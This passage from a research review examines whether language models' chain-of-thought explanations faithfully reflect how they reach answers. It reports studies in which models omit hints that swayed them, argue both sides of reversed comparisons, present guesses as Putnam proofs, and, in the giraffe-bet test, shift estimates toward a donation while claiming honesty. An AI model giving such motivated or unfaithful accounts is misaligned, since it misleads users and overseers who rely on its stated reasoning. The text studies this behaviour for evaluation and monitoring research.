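The most effective hint was an answer inserted into the model's side of the conversation, followed by a request that the model explain its reasoning. An answer hidden in a metadata tag had the least effect, and an expert's opinion fell in between. Hints changed answers least on algebra and most on commonsense questions, where an argument for the hinted option is probably easier to find.

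The researchers removed cases where the reasoning mentioned the hint, then trained probes on the rest. One set of probes used the residual stream just before the first token of reasoning, and another used it just after the last. For comparison, they gave GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, the whole prompt, reasoning and answer, along with a description of how they had inserted the hint, and had it rate how likely the answer was to depend on the hint.

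Probes applied before any reasoning separated motivated from aligned responses about as well as GPT-5-nano did with the full text. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, by a clear margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama. In a harder test, the early probes had to pick out motivated responses from all others, including those where the model would resist the hint. Their AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.82.

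Before a model writes anything, its activations contain information about whether the hint will change its answer. This fits the idea that the model has already chosen the hinted answer and will then justify it. But a probe could get similar results by detecting that the question is difficult, or that the hint conflicts with the answer the model would otherwise probably give. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes rely on and whether those features help cause the behaviour. The probes also had an advantage over GPT-5-nano in the comparison, because they were trained on many labelled examples of these same hints, while GPT-5-nano worked from instructions.

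Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify which option the hint favoured. On MMLU questions where the hint was an expert's opinion, accuracy in one layer of Qwen was 0.99 at the start of the reasoning, fell to about 0.25 (chance level) in the middle, and rose to 0.95 by the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. At the end, the probes could usually still identify the hinted option when the model had chosen a different one, so the rise doesn't only reflect the chosen answer.

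The hint may still matter during the dip in the middle of the U-shaped curve. It is still in the prompt, so the network can draw on it even when a probe can't detect it in the current activations. The researchers present the curve as a single example, from one model, one dataset and one kind of hint.

### Whether silence means rationalisation

A hint can change an answer by changing the reasoning that leads to it, as the remark about the nurse did in the leftover rice example. An explanation that gives this reasoning but leaves out the hint isn't post hoc.

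Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that researchers have often mistaken incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. An explanation may omit the hint simply because any short explanation has to leave many things out. They first reproduced the usual result on three small models, three sets of questions and three kinds of hint. In every combination, at least 80% of the answers that changed came with reasoning that didn't mention the hint. They then applied other tests to the explanations that left out the hint.

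In one test, researchers replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots and counted the reasoning as faithful if the answer changed. In many settings, more than 20% of the explanations that didn't mention the hint were faithful by this measure. The figure was 60% for Llama-3.2-3B when black squares marked the hinted option, and in the other 40% of cases the model gave the same answer without its reasoning.

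In a second test, they retrained the model to forget one written step, then asked the question again without any reasoning. They counted an explanation as faithful if forgetting any of its steps changed the answer. At least half of the Llama-3.2-3B explanations that left out the hint passed, regardless of the set of questions or the hint used. But the test applies only where the model gives the hinted answer both with and without its reasoning. A pass suggests that the answer relied on knowledge expressed in the explanation, not that the model needed to write it. An explanation that passes could therefore be both post hoc and partly true.

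Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether a model that omits the hint once would mention it on another attempt. They drew 128 samples per question, kept those that gave the hinted answer, and estimated the chance that at least one explanation in a group of k would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance approached 90% for Gemma-3-4B in groups of 16 but stayed below 50% for the other two small models. When the hint was metadata or black squares, the chance hardly rose with larger groups. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness under the professor hint is incompleteness.

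That conclusion seems too strong. If a model mentions the hint in 10% of its explanations, there is an 81% chance that at least one of 16 independent samples will mention it. If it mentions the hint in 0.1% of them, the chance is only 1.6%. Different rates of disclosure can therefore produce both steep and flat curves. The experiment shows that the model can mention the professor, but a user normally gets only one explanation. Zaman and Srivastava also attribute the omissions partly to tight token limits, but they drew more samples, not longer ones, and Claude's explanations that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it.

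Their best argument comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning. Let B be the hinted answer, Q the question, C the reasoning written without the hint, and C′ the reasoning written with it:

direct effect = p(B | Q + hint, C) − p(B | Q, C)

indirect effect = p(B | Q, C′) − p(B | Q, C)

Suppose the model gives B a probability of 0.10 when the prompt has no hint and the reasoning was generated without one. If adding the hint but keeping that reasoning raises the probability to 0.30, the direct effect is 0.20. If leaving the hint out but using the reasoning generated with it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.45, the indirect effect is 0.35.

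When the hint was a professor's opinion, the average indirect effect on the hinted answer differed reliably from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, although the reasoning never mentioned the professor. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect when metadata gave away the answer, but the indirect effect was larger when the hint used black squares.

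Larger models gave mixed results. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed up to 72% of the answers whose explanations left out the black-squares hint, but almost none of those that left out the metadata hint, except for Qwen-3-32B on one set of questions. Qwen-3-32B's indirect effect was negative under the metadata hint, meaning that the reasoning it wrote with the hint made the hinted answer less likely when moved to a prompt without the hint. If the model still chose the hinted answer, the hint must have influenced it by some route other than the written reasoning.

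The judge that looked for mentions of hints was also inaccurate. Only 36% of the explanations it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dots and forgetting tests on explanations with no hint-related words, and their conclusions held.

An indirect effect shows that the reasoning can push a model towards the hinted answer, but not that the model needed the reasoning when the hint was also present. Text that argues for B, and perhaps ends by choosing it, would probably make B more likely even if the model had written it to defend an answer that was already settled.

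In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) took reasoning a model had written after seeing a hint and added it, one sentence at a time, to the same question without the hint. They first ran a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs 100 times on each MMLU question, with and without a professor's hint. They chose 40 questions where the hint made the suggested wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely, and for each they selected one chain of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then gave the model the question without the hint and the first sentence of that reasoning, let it finish 100 times, and repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

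As Macar and colleagues added sentences, the hinted answer usually became more common gradually. They call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint biases a series of small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often precedes a change of direction, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. The gradual rise suggests that the effect doesn't come only from a conclusion stated at the end, but the model could still have settled on its answer early and written every sentence under that influence.

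The findings about disclosure are still evidence that explanations leave out influences that matter. A reader who doesn't learn that a hint, such as a professor's opinion, changed the answer will be wrong about what the model would have said without it. But the omission alone can't show that the model settled on its answer before the reasoning began. To establish that, researchers also have to leave the hint in place, alter the reasoning, and test whether the answer changes.

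### Training models to ignore the hint

Chua and colleagues tried to reduce the influence of hints with bias-augmented consistency training. A model first answers a question without a hint and writes out its reasoning. The researchers then add a hint towards a randomly chosen option and train the model to produce its original reasoning. They don't need to know the correct answer or check the reasoning, because the target is the model's own response without the hint.

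They trained GPT-3.5 on 10,000 such examples, half with written reasoning and half without. All the hints were answers suggested by the user. To separate the effect of the method from that of extra training, they also trained a control model on its own responses to plain prompts. They measured bias as the increase in how often a model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt favoured that answer. They report this increase in percentage points for nearly all the biases they tested.

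On new sets of questions, the training cut the bias from a user's suggestion by 86%, from 23 to 3, compared with 16 for the control model. It also reduced the average across eight kinds of bias that it hadn't included by 37%, from 43 to 27, while the control model averaged 38. One of these tests placed a wrong answer in the model's side of the conversation and asked for an explanation. Bias there fell only from 33 to 25, so the model still often defended an answer it had apparently given.

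The method had the least effect when the prompt contained a full argument for a wrong answer (from 67 to 59) or when the order of the options caused the bias (from 51 to 49). Chua and colleagues suggest that a model can easily copy flawed steps from an argument, while a bias caused by option order involves no text that the model can learn to ignore.

The training also reduced cases that a human reviewer would struggle to catch, in which the reasoning was logically coherent and supported the biased answer. These fell from 27.2% to 15.1% of GPT-3.5's responses to biased MMLU prompts.

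But the method did not teach the model to report what influenced it. In a manual check of answers that followed the user's suggestion, GPT-3.5 acknowledged the influence 4% of the time before training and never afterwards. Its explanations became more reliable because hints changed fewer of its answers. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tries to improve the explanation itself. A model rewrites its reasoning up to ten times, until a second model can use it to predict how the first will answer a changed version of the question.

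## Contradictory answers to the same comparison, each with its own justification

In the hint experiments, researchers put an influence into the prompt and then looked for it in the explanation. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, used prompts with no planted influence. They asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, in a separate conversation, whether Y was bigger than X. The correct answer to one question must be Yes and to the other No, but models sometimes answered Yes to both or No to both, with a plausible argument each time.

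They call this implicit post-hoc rationalisation. The name assumes that the model leans towards Yes or No on a certain kind of question and then writes reasoning to suit. The contradictions are much better established than this theory of their cause.

### Telling a systematic contradiction from noise

Arcuschin and colleagues built 4,834 pairs of questions from a dataset of facts about people, places, books, films and newspaper articles. In one pair, one question is whether Lota, in Chile, has a larger area than Buffalo, New York, and the other is whether Buffalo has the larger area. To make the questions hard, they chose fairly obscure subjects with fairly close values. They told each model that the question had a clear Yes or No answer and asked it to think step by step. Each model answered each question ten times, and they used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to record the final answers.

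An unsure model will sometimes contradict itself by chance, so one pair of conflicting answers is weak evidence. One requirement for counting a pair of questions as contradictory is that the model's accuracy on the two differs by at least 50 percentage points. Suppose the model answers Yes nine times out of ten when Yes is correct, and eight times out of ten to the reversed question, where No is correct. Its accuracy is 90% on the first question and 20% on the second, a gap of 70 points.

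The pair must also come from a template on which the model is biased toward Yes or No. A template is the set of all questions about one property in one direction, such as "larger area". Half of the correct answers in each template are Yes, so an unbiased model should say Yes about half the time. The model's share of Yes answers must differ from 50% by at least 5 percentage points, and it must score lower on the question in the pair where the bias favours the wrong answer. A model that chose Yes or No at random would show a 50-point gap on about 4% of pairs, but very few of those pairs would count because its share of Yes answers in each template would be close to 50%.

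Some pairs still meet the criteria by chance. For the eight models with the lowest rates, the researchers collected 100 answers to each question in the contradictory pairs instead of ten. On average, 76.5% of the pairs still met the criteria. The criteria also include fairly mild contradictions. One pair qualified because DeepSeek R1 answered No every time to one question and six times out of ten to its reverse.

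### Facts and standards that change with the question

When asked whether the Indian film *Taal* came out later than another Indian film, *Puratchikkaaran*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking answered Yes 25 times out of 25. When asked whether *Puratchikkaaran* came out later than *Taal*, it answered Yes 23 times out of 25. It always correctly dated *Taal* to 1999. In one response to the first question, it dated *Puratchikkaaran* to 1990 and concluded that *Taal* came out nine years later. In one response to the second, it dated *Puratchikkaaran* to 2013 and drew the opposite conclusion, which also followed from the dates it gave.

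The model couldn't reliably recall the date. When the researchers asked for it directly, with extended thinking, it answered 2008, 1987, 1987, 2008–2009 and 2013. If the model had been picking from that range regardless of the question, it would often have answered No, but it did so only twice in 50 attempts. The wording of the question evidently affected which date it produced. Some uncertainty appeared in 32% of its thinking, but never in its final replies.

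In other pairs, the model uses the same facts for both questions but applies a different standard to each. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered No 63% of the time when asked whether Salar de Arizaro, in Argentina, is south of the Ajay River, in India. The justification in many of these responses was that "south of" means nothing for places on different continents. For the reversed question, the model compared the latitudes, 24° south in Argentina and 23° north in India, and answered No 99% of the time.

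Sometimes the reasoning doesn't support the answer, a pattern the researchers call answer flipping. In one response, Claude 3.5 Sonnet placed a New Hampshire county west of the Rhode Island coast, then concluded that the New Hampshire county was not west of the county on that coast.

### How often it happened

The table gives the rate for some of the models and the approximate number of pairs the rate is based on. The last two columns show how many of those contradictory pairs included changed facts or flipped answers, according to an automatic judge. A pair can include both.

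| Model | Contradictory pairs | Number | Facts changed | Answer flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | 652 | 51% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | 359 | 67% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | 105 | 36% | 59% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | 1.84% | 89 | 14% | 94% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% | 24 | 100% | 7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% | 18 | 100% | 8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, long thinking | 0.25% | 12 | 78% | 56% |
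| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% | 7 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short thinking | 0.04% | 2 | 100% | 0% |

The rates are shares of all 4,834 pairs, so they don't estimate how many explanations are false. They also don't apply to everyday questions, because the researchers chose hard comparisons between obscure things.

The paper's abstract quotes a rate of 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but that version was limited to 1,024 tokens of thinking. With up to 64,000 tokens, the rate was 0.25%. The rate may be higher because the long-thinking version answered "unknown" less often, not because it was less consistent, since an "unknown" can't contradict another answer. The short-thinking version gave at least one "unknown" answer to 27.1% of the questions, compared with 6.5% for the long-thinking version. About 80% of the pairs on which the long-thinking version contradicted itself had drawn at least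 one "unknown" from the short-thinking version.

The last column affects how well the term "rationalisation" fits. If the text supports Yes and the model answers No, the text doesn't justify the answer, and a careful reader could spot the problem in a single response. The judge found this kind of flipping in nearly all of the contradictory pairs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off. It over-reported flipping, since human annotators had marked it in only about half of the pairs that the judge did, although some of the extra cases turned out to be real. Even so, the general label covers many pairs that aren't rationalisation in the usual sense.

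Pairs with changed facts are much harder for a reader to catch. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, the researchers point out that a single response of this kind looks the same as an honest mistake. A reader needs to see both answers to notice the pattern.

### The evidence for a lean towards Yes or No

The simplest evidence is that on many templates, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B both answered Yes far more or far less than half the time, although the correct answers were evenly split. The contradictory pairs follow the same bias, but that isn't further evidence, because only pairs that followed it were included.

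Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for the tendency towards Yes or No inside Llama 3.3 70B. They trained probes on activations recorded during prompt processing, before the model wrote any reasoning, to predict how often it would answer Yes across all the questions from a template. On questions the probes hadn't been trained on, the best one accounted for about 67% of the variation between templates.

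This suggests that the lean is predictable before the reasoning starts, but the probe may only be detecting the kind of question. Nine of the 29 question sets were about the latitude of places such as cities, colleges and counties, so when the researchers held out one of these sets, the probe was still trained on the other eight. The 67% is also the best result from many combinations of layer and position, so it is probably somewhat too high.

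The researchers call their evidence on the cause "preliminary", which seems right, because a probe alone can't show that the lean produces the contradictions. Their proposed next step is to steer the model along the direction the probe found.

Other work confirms that such leans exist, but their direction varies. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models tended to answer No whether No meant agreement or disagreement. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports strong leans towards Yes in some models and towards No in others.

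### Ambiguous questions, unstable knowledge and ordinary error

A model can contradict itself without rationalising if a question has two reasonable readings. Ambiguous questions were a problem in earlier versions of the study, which found contradiction rates of 3.2% to 19.6%. Better filtering lowered the rates to between 0.04% and 13.5%. One annotator then judged 2.0% of a sample of the remaining pairs to be ambiguous, and a second judged 1.5% to be ambiguous.

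Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that ambiguity can't explain their results. That is right for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose rates are several times higher than 2%, but it doesn't follow for the models below 0.5%, whose few contradictory pairs could all come from the remaining ambiguous questions. One of their examples from Claude 3.7 Sonnet concerns the area of the city of Mérida, which the Spanish Wikipedia gives as 27 square kilometres and the English one as 59.

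Forcing models to choose between Yes and No doesn't explain much of the effect in the worst models. Allowing "N/A" as an answer reduced GPT-4o-mini's rate only from 13.49% to 12.81%. ChatGPT-4o's rate fell from 0.49% to 0.06%, so uncertainty may account for most of its contradictions.

Unstable knowledge is harder to rule out, because it could produce the same responses as post-hoc rationalisation. The wording of the film question might have made the model more likely to produce an early or late date, and that date might then have determined the answer. In that case the reasoning did lead to the answer, although it started from an invented fact. This would be closer to the nudged reasoning that Macar and colleagues described than to a defence of a settled answer.

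Arcuschin and colleagues reply that some contradictions involve no change of facts. Among models with at least 30 contradictory pairs, an automatic judge reported that a median of 18% of the pairs switched arguments while the facts stayed the same. Examples like the Argentine one support this, but the 18% figure is unreliable because human annotators had found a switch in only 32% of the pairs where the judge reported one.

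The contradictions might come from a preference for whichever item the question names first, rather than from the lean towards "Yes" or "No" that Arcuschin and colleagues propose. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models questions such as "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" and separately asked for the figures. The models' choices often contradicted their own figures, and the strongest shortcut was the order in which the question named the two items. A model that prefers the first item will say Yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", and its explanations would still leave out this influence.

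Reasoning step by step made the models that Lehmann and colleagues tested rely more on their own figures, but it doesn't reliably remove order effects. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested economic choices in four small models. When the models explained their reasoning before choosing, the preference for options in a particular position grew in three of them and reversed in the fourth.

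### A related test on newer models

Newer models have replaced all those in the table, and no one seems to have published a rerun of the reversed questions on current ones. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on models including Claude Opus 4.8. They also compared answers to paired prompts, but the prompts in each pair differed in a detail that shouldn't affect the answer.

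In one task, the user asks for the number of spots on all living giraffes and mentions a bet. A good cause receives a donation if the estimate is above a threshold in one version of the prompt, and if it is not above the threshold in the other. Most models shifted their estimates at least somewhat towards the side that triggered the donation. In one case, the donation required an estimate of no more than 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while insisting that it was giving its honest figure. Qwen and Gemini models more often wrote openly that they were aiming for the good cause.

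The giraffe calculation is a clearer case of reasoning towards a wanted result than most of the reversed comparisons, because the model keeps changing its estimate until it passes the threshold. But the bet is in the prompt, as a hint would be, so the test doesn't show how often models contradict themselves when nobody gives them a reason to prefer an answer. The researchers also relied mainly on summaries of the reasoning for Claude and other closed models. They developed most of the tasks on Claude models, so they warn against using the results to rank companies.

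### Shortcuts presented as proof

Arcuschin and colleagues also studied faulty arguments for correct answers. They selected 215 problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates, leaving out those whose answers were easy to guess. They gave the problems to six models and examined only the solutions that reached the correct answer.

One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n there are positive whole numbers a, b and c such that:

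2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ

The answer is n = 1 only. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" there were no solutions for any n ≥ 2, but the response contains no such examination. One failed attempt can't rule out other values for n = 2, let alone every larger n.

The researchers call this an unfaithful illogical shortcut. To find these shortcuts, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking answer eight questions about each step that led to the answer, including whether the step was obviously invalid and whether the model being evaluated ever admitted this. They then checked the flagged responses by hand and confirmed shortcuts in 13 of 69 correct solutions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking and 5 of 114 with it. They also confirmed shortcuts in 3 of 81 correct solutions from DeepSeek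 V3 and 2 of 172 from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1.

The reversed comparisons reveal an influence on the answer that the explanation omits, but each argument may be valid if one accepts its factual claims. In the Putnam solutions, the flaw is in the argument itself, and an expert can find it without seeing a second response. The flaw doesn't show that the model had settled on the answer before writing the proof. The model may have guessed from a pattern and presented the guess as a proof, remembered the answer from training, or simply written a bad proof.

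Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the problem above comes from the December 2024 exam, held after the model's stated training cutoff. The researchers also generated 26 new solutions to the problems where Claude without thinking had taken a shortcut. Seventeen contained shortcuts, and only 5 of those reached the right answer, which looks more like guessing than recall.

To test whether the models could recognise the bad steps, the researchers showed them their own solutions in a new conversation. Claude without thinking reported an illogical step in all 13 of its correct solutions where the researchers had confirmed one, but also in 40 of the other 56, where they had confirmed none. The researchers take the 13 detections as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their errors. Given so many false alarms, the detections are weak evidence that Claude can tell a bad step from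 a good one, and even weaker evidence of what it registered while writing the proof.

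## What happens to the answer when the reasoning is cut or altered

The reversed questions show that a model's answers can conflict, but not whether the model used the reasoning it wrote for each one. A more direct approach is to keep the question the same, change the reasoning, and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic set out the basic tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Other researchers have since reused these tests and argued about what the results mean.

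### Four ways to interfere with a chain of thought

Lanham and colleagues used a 175-billion-parameter assistant that predates reasoning models. They gave it questions from eight multiple-choice sets and collected 100 chains of thought per question, averaging four sentences each. After each chain, they asked the assistant for the single most likely answer.

In the early answering test, researchers cut off the chain of thought before the first sentence and after each one, and made the model answer immediately. They then counted how often this answer matched the one the model gave after the complete chain.

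Lanham and colleagues tested the effect of mistakes by having another model rewrite one sentence of the reasoning to contain an error, then having the original model continue from there. In one question, the model had to work out what share of an imaginary people own at least four televisions, given that 30% own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. It had correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, it calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%. They report that the model often picks the nearest option in such cases, but here 7.2% was slightly nearer. If the model had picked 7.2%, the test would have recorded no effect, even though the model had used the wrong figure in its calculation.

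The other two tests check whether the reasoning helps the model in a way unrelated to its meaning. For example, the choice of words or punctuation might carry a hidden code. To test this, another model reworded the opening sentences without seeing the question, and the original model finished the chain. Its accuracy hardly changed, so a code in the wording is unlikely to explain the benefit of reasoning.

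Writing more text also gives the network more computation before it answers, which might improve the answer regardless of the text's content. To test this, Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. The dots didn't improve accuracy on any set of questions, and long rows slightly reduced it on some. According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, researchers can train a model to benefit from dots, but only with special supervision, and the dots still help less than real reasoning. The test doesn't rule out hidden computation, since a model may be able to perform computations while writing ordinary sentences that it can't perform while reading unfamiliar rows of dots.

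### The area over the curve

Early answering produces a curve for each set of questions. Let a(x) be the share of answers that match the final one when the model sees only a fraction x of its reasoning. If the model relies heavily on the text, a(x) starts low and rises late. Lanham and colleagues summarise the curve by the area between it and perfect agreement:

area = ∫₀¹ [1 − a(x)] dx

A larger area means more reliance. Here are two invented tasks:

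| Share of the reasoning shown | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Task B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.36 |

For task A, the gaps between the curve and perfect agreement are 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0. With straight lines between the points, the area is the spacing, 0.25, times the sum of the gaps, with the two end gaps halved. That gives 0.25 × (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0 + 0) = 0.10. For task B, it is 0.25 × (0.35 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0), or about 0.36. Without any reasoning, the model would usually have given the same answer in task A and a different one in task B, where many of its answers changed in the second half of the text.

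The area is an average, so it can't be applied to a particular chain of thought. A task would also score about 0.10 if the reasoning had no effect on nine questions out of ten, but the answer to the tenth depended on it down to the last sentence. The area also doesn't show how much the answer depends on each step. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) points out that tests on the whole text have this limitation, which is why other researchers alter single steps.

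Guessing also keeps the area from getting much above 0.5 on yes-or-no questions, because a model that guesses when it has no reasoning will still match its final answer about half the time. The area also doesn't reflect changes in confidence that leave the answer the same. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) instead uses a graded measure of how much of the answer's lead over the other options disappears when the researchers corrupt the reasoning.

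### Differences between tasks and between models

The table gives the two areas that Lanham and colleagues measured for each set of questions, along with the model's accuracy.

| Questions | Area, early answering | Area, mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
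| HellaSwag (completing texts) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning changed more than 60% of the answers to the algebra problems, but fewer than 10% in each of the three science sets. The two tests rank the sets in nearly the same order. The areas for mistakes are larger in every set, perhaps partly because the model wrote a new ending to its reasoning each time, which sometimes changes the answer even without a mistake.

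How much the model relied on its reasoning was not closely related to how much the reasoning improved its accuracy. On the logic questions, the model relied on its reasoning a good deal, but its accuracy rose by only one percentage point. On HellaSwag, it evidently used its reasoning but was less accurate with it than without it.

To study the effect of size, Lanham and colleagues compared the answers models gave with reasoning to those they gave without it (the 0% point on the curve). On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion, and on six of them it changed its answer more often than any other model, including smaller ones. The researchers then controlled the difficulty by having the models add between 2 and 16 numbers. The answers with and without reasoning agreed more often when the sums were easier or the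 model was larger.

Lanham and colleagues conclude that people who need faithful explanations, for instance in medicine, may have to choose a less capable model than the best available. This assumes that models which rely more on their written reasoning also explain themselves more accurately, and the researchers didn't test that.

### From an unchanged answer to a rationalisation

If a model would give the same answer after every chain of thought it is likely to write, the text did not determine the answer. Early answering provides only indirect evidence of this, because researchers compare a complete chain with a shortened version of itself, not with other complete chains the model might have written.

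An explanation is a rationalisation only if the settled answer also influenced the text, and an unchanged answer doesn't show that it did. For example, a model might answer "yes" to nearly every question about whether two chemicals react, and also recite a textbook passage about the chemicals named. Cutting the passage would leave the "yes" in place, even though the "yes" didn't produce the passage. The question produced both, as in the common-cause pattern.

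Lanham and colleagues call reasoning "post-hoc" if it was produced after the conclusion was guaranteed, whether or not the answer shaped the reasons. They also state that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, and that reasoning can be unfaithful without being post-hoc. Their results would support the stronger conclusion, that the model made up reasons for an answer it had already chosen, only with further evidence that the answer shaped the reasons.

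### How a strong leaning affects the text

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for such evidence in three small models: Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B. They took the probabilities that a model gives to the options without any reasoning as a stand-in for its prior belief. They measured the strength of this belief by its entropy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

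H = −(1 / log n) × Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here n is the number of options and pᵢ is the probability of option i. If a model gives one of five options a probability of 0.96 and each of the others 0.01, H is about 0.14, which indicates a strong belief. If it gives all five the same probability, H is 1.

The main analysis concerns Mistral-7B on commonsense questions. A majority vote of four other models determined which answer each chain of thought supported. When Mistral-7B was confident at the start, its reasoning was shorter and concentrated on explaining one answer, with less about why the other options were wrong. It also more often supported the answer the model had initially favoured.

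These results are consistent with the answer shaping the text, but they could also arise because some questions are easy, and a model may be both confident and brief about those. Easiness is a less convincing explanation for the cases where the model was confidently wrong, which also tended to stay wrong after reasoning. Even there, a single misconception could have produced the wrong answer and the wrong text separately. The evidence is also correlational, and many of the correlations use averages over groups of similar questions, which usually makes them look stronger than correlations across individual questions.

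Wan and colleagues also had two models read each other's reasoning on questions where it supported a different answer from the reader's first choice. When OLMo2-7B read reasoning written by Mistral-7B, it switched to the answer the reasoning supported 50% of the time if its own belief was strong and 78% if it was weak. With the roles reversed on questions about social situations, the figures were 38% and 70%. Models are thus less likely to follow reasoning that contradicts a strong prior belief. Resisting the reasoning isn't always a fault, because the reasoning may have been wrong.

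### Reasoning that a model uses but does not need

A model's answer may stay the same when its written reasoning is removed, because the model might be able both to solve the problem within the network and to reach the same result by reading and following its written steps. Similarly, a person asked to show their work for 4 + 7 may count through the steps on paper but also remember the answer, so they can still answer 11 if someone takes the paper away.

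Early answering can't distinguish this from a model that ignores its text. Inserting mistakes is more informative, because the text and the internal computation then lead to different answers. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which studies how the role of the text depends on task difficulty, describes early answering as a test of whether the model needs its reasoning, and inserted mistakes as a test of whether the reasoning constrains what comes next. The two tests can give opposite results, as they did on the anachronism questions from Cox and colleagues.

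Written reasoning can also lead convincingly to the answer, and agree with it every time, while the model answers straight from the prompt. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) therefore distinguishes sufficiency from necessity. Reasoning is sufficient if it determines the answer, and necessary if changing it changes the answer.

A small area shows only that the model could have given the same answer without the text. The model may still have used the text, and the text may still correctly describe how the network arrives at the answer. Even so, the text is weaker evidence for a monitor, because the model would have given the same answer if it had written something misleading.

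### When the model is right to override a mistake

Critics have a different complaint about planted errors. In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the blogger nostalgebraist imagines a psychology experiment in which a volunteer is asked which language people mostly speak in Paris. The experimenter switches on a machine that takes over the volunteer's voice, and the volunteer hears themselves explain that Paris is in France and that everyone in France speaks Italian. The machine switches off just before the last word of the conclusion, leaving the volunteer to supply it.

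A volunteer who says "Italian" is consistent but wrong, while one who says "French" is right but, by the experimenter's standard, has given an unfaithful explanation and must have had secret reasons. If a developer wants a model to be honest, "French" is surely the better answer. nostalgebraist adds that larger models may appear less faithful just because more questions are as easy for them as the one about Paris is for most people. Lanham and colleagues had suggested much the same explanation for their results on model size.

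This is a good argument against treating an overridden mistake as dishonesty. But the more modest inference still holds, because a volunteer who says "French" clearly knew the answer independently of the words that came out. We can't infer from this how the same person explains things when nobody is operating the machine.

The experiment also differs from the analogy in that Lanham and colleagues let the model continue its reasoning after the mistake, so it could correct the error openly. If the model wrote that a step was wrong, fixed it and returned to its original answer, they still scored the case as one where the reasoning had no influence.

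Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, show how much this matters. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, add pairs of three-digit numbers in written steps. They changed a number in the steps, let the model continue, and sorted 60 of the continuations by hand:

| What the model did | Share, by hand |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% |
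| Added an odd extra step that led back to the right sum | 10.0% |
| Reasoned from the error, then gave the right sum anyway | 13.3% |
| Followed the error to a wrong sum | 3.3% |

The odd extra steps look very much like rationalisation. In one, the model had to continue from "252 + 500" when the second number should have been 175, and it subtracted the difference, 325. In the cases where it gave the right sum anyway, it might calculate 601 and then give the sum as 901. But all the rows except the last end with the original answer, so the score for mistakes would treat about 97% of these continuations as signs of post-hoc reasoning, although in most of them the model had corrected a bad step, as a careful reasoner would. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted all 3,072 continuations, it classed fewer as corrections (66.6%) and more as errors that led to a wrong sum (11.7%), but the overall pattern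 was similar.

Kang and colleagues leave open whether any given correction is genuine reasoning. The model may have checked the step and found it wrong, or it may have already had the total and detected that the text was leading to a different one, and the written correction looks the same in both cases.

### Scores that follow accuracy

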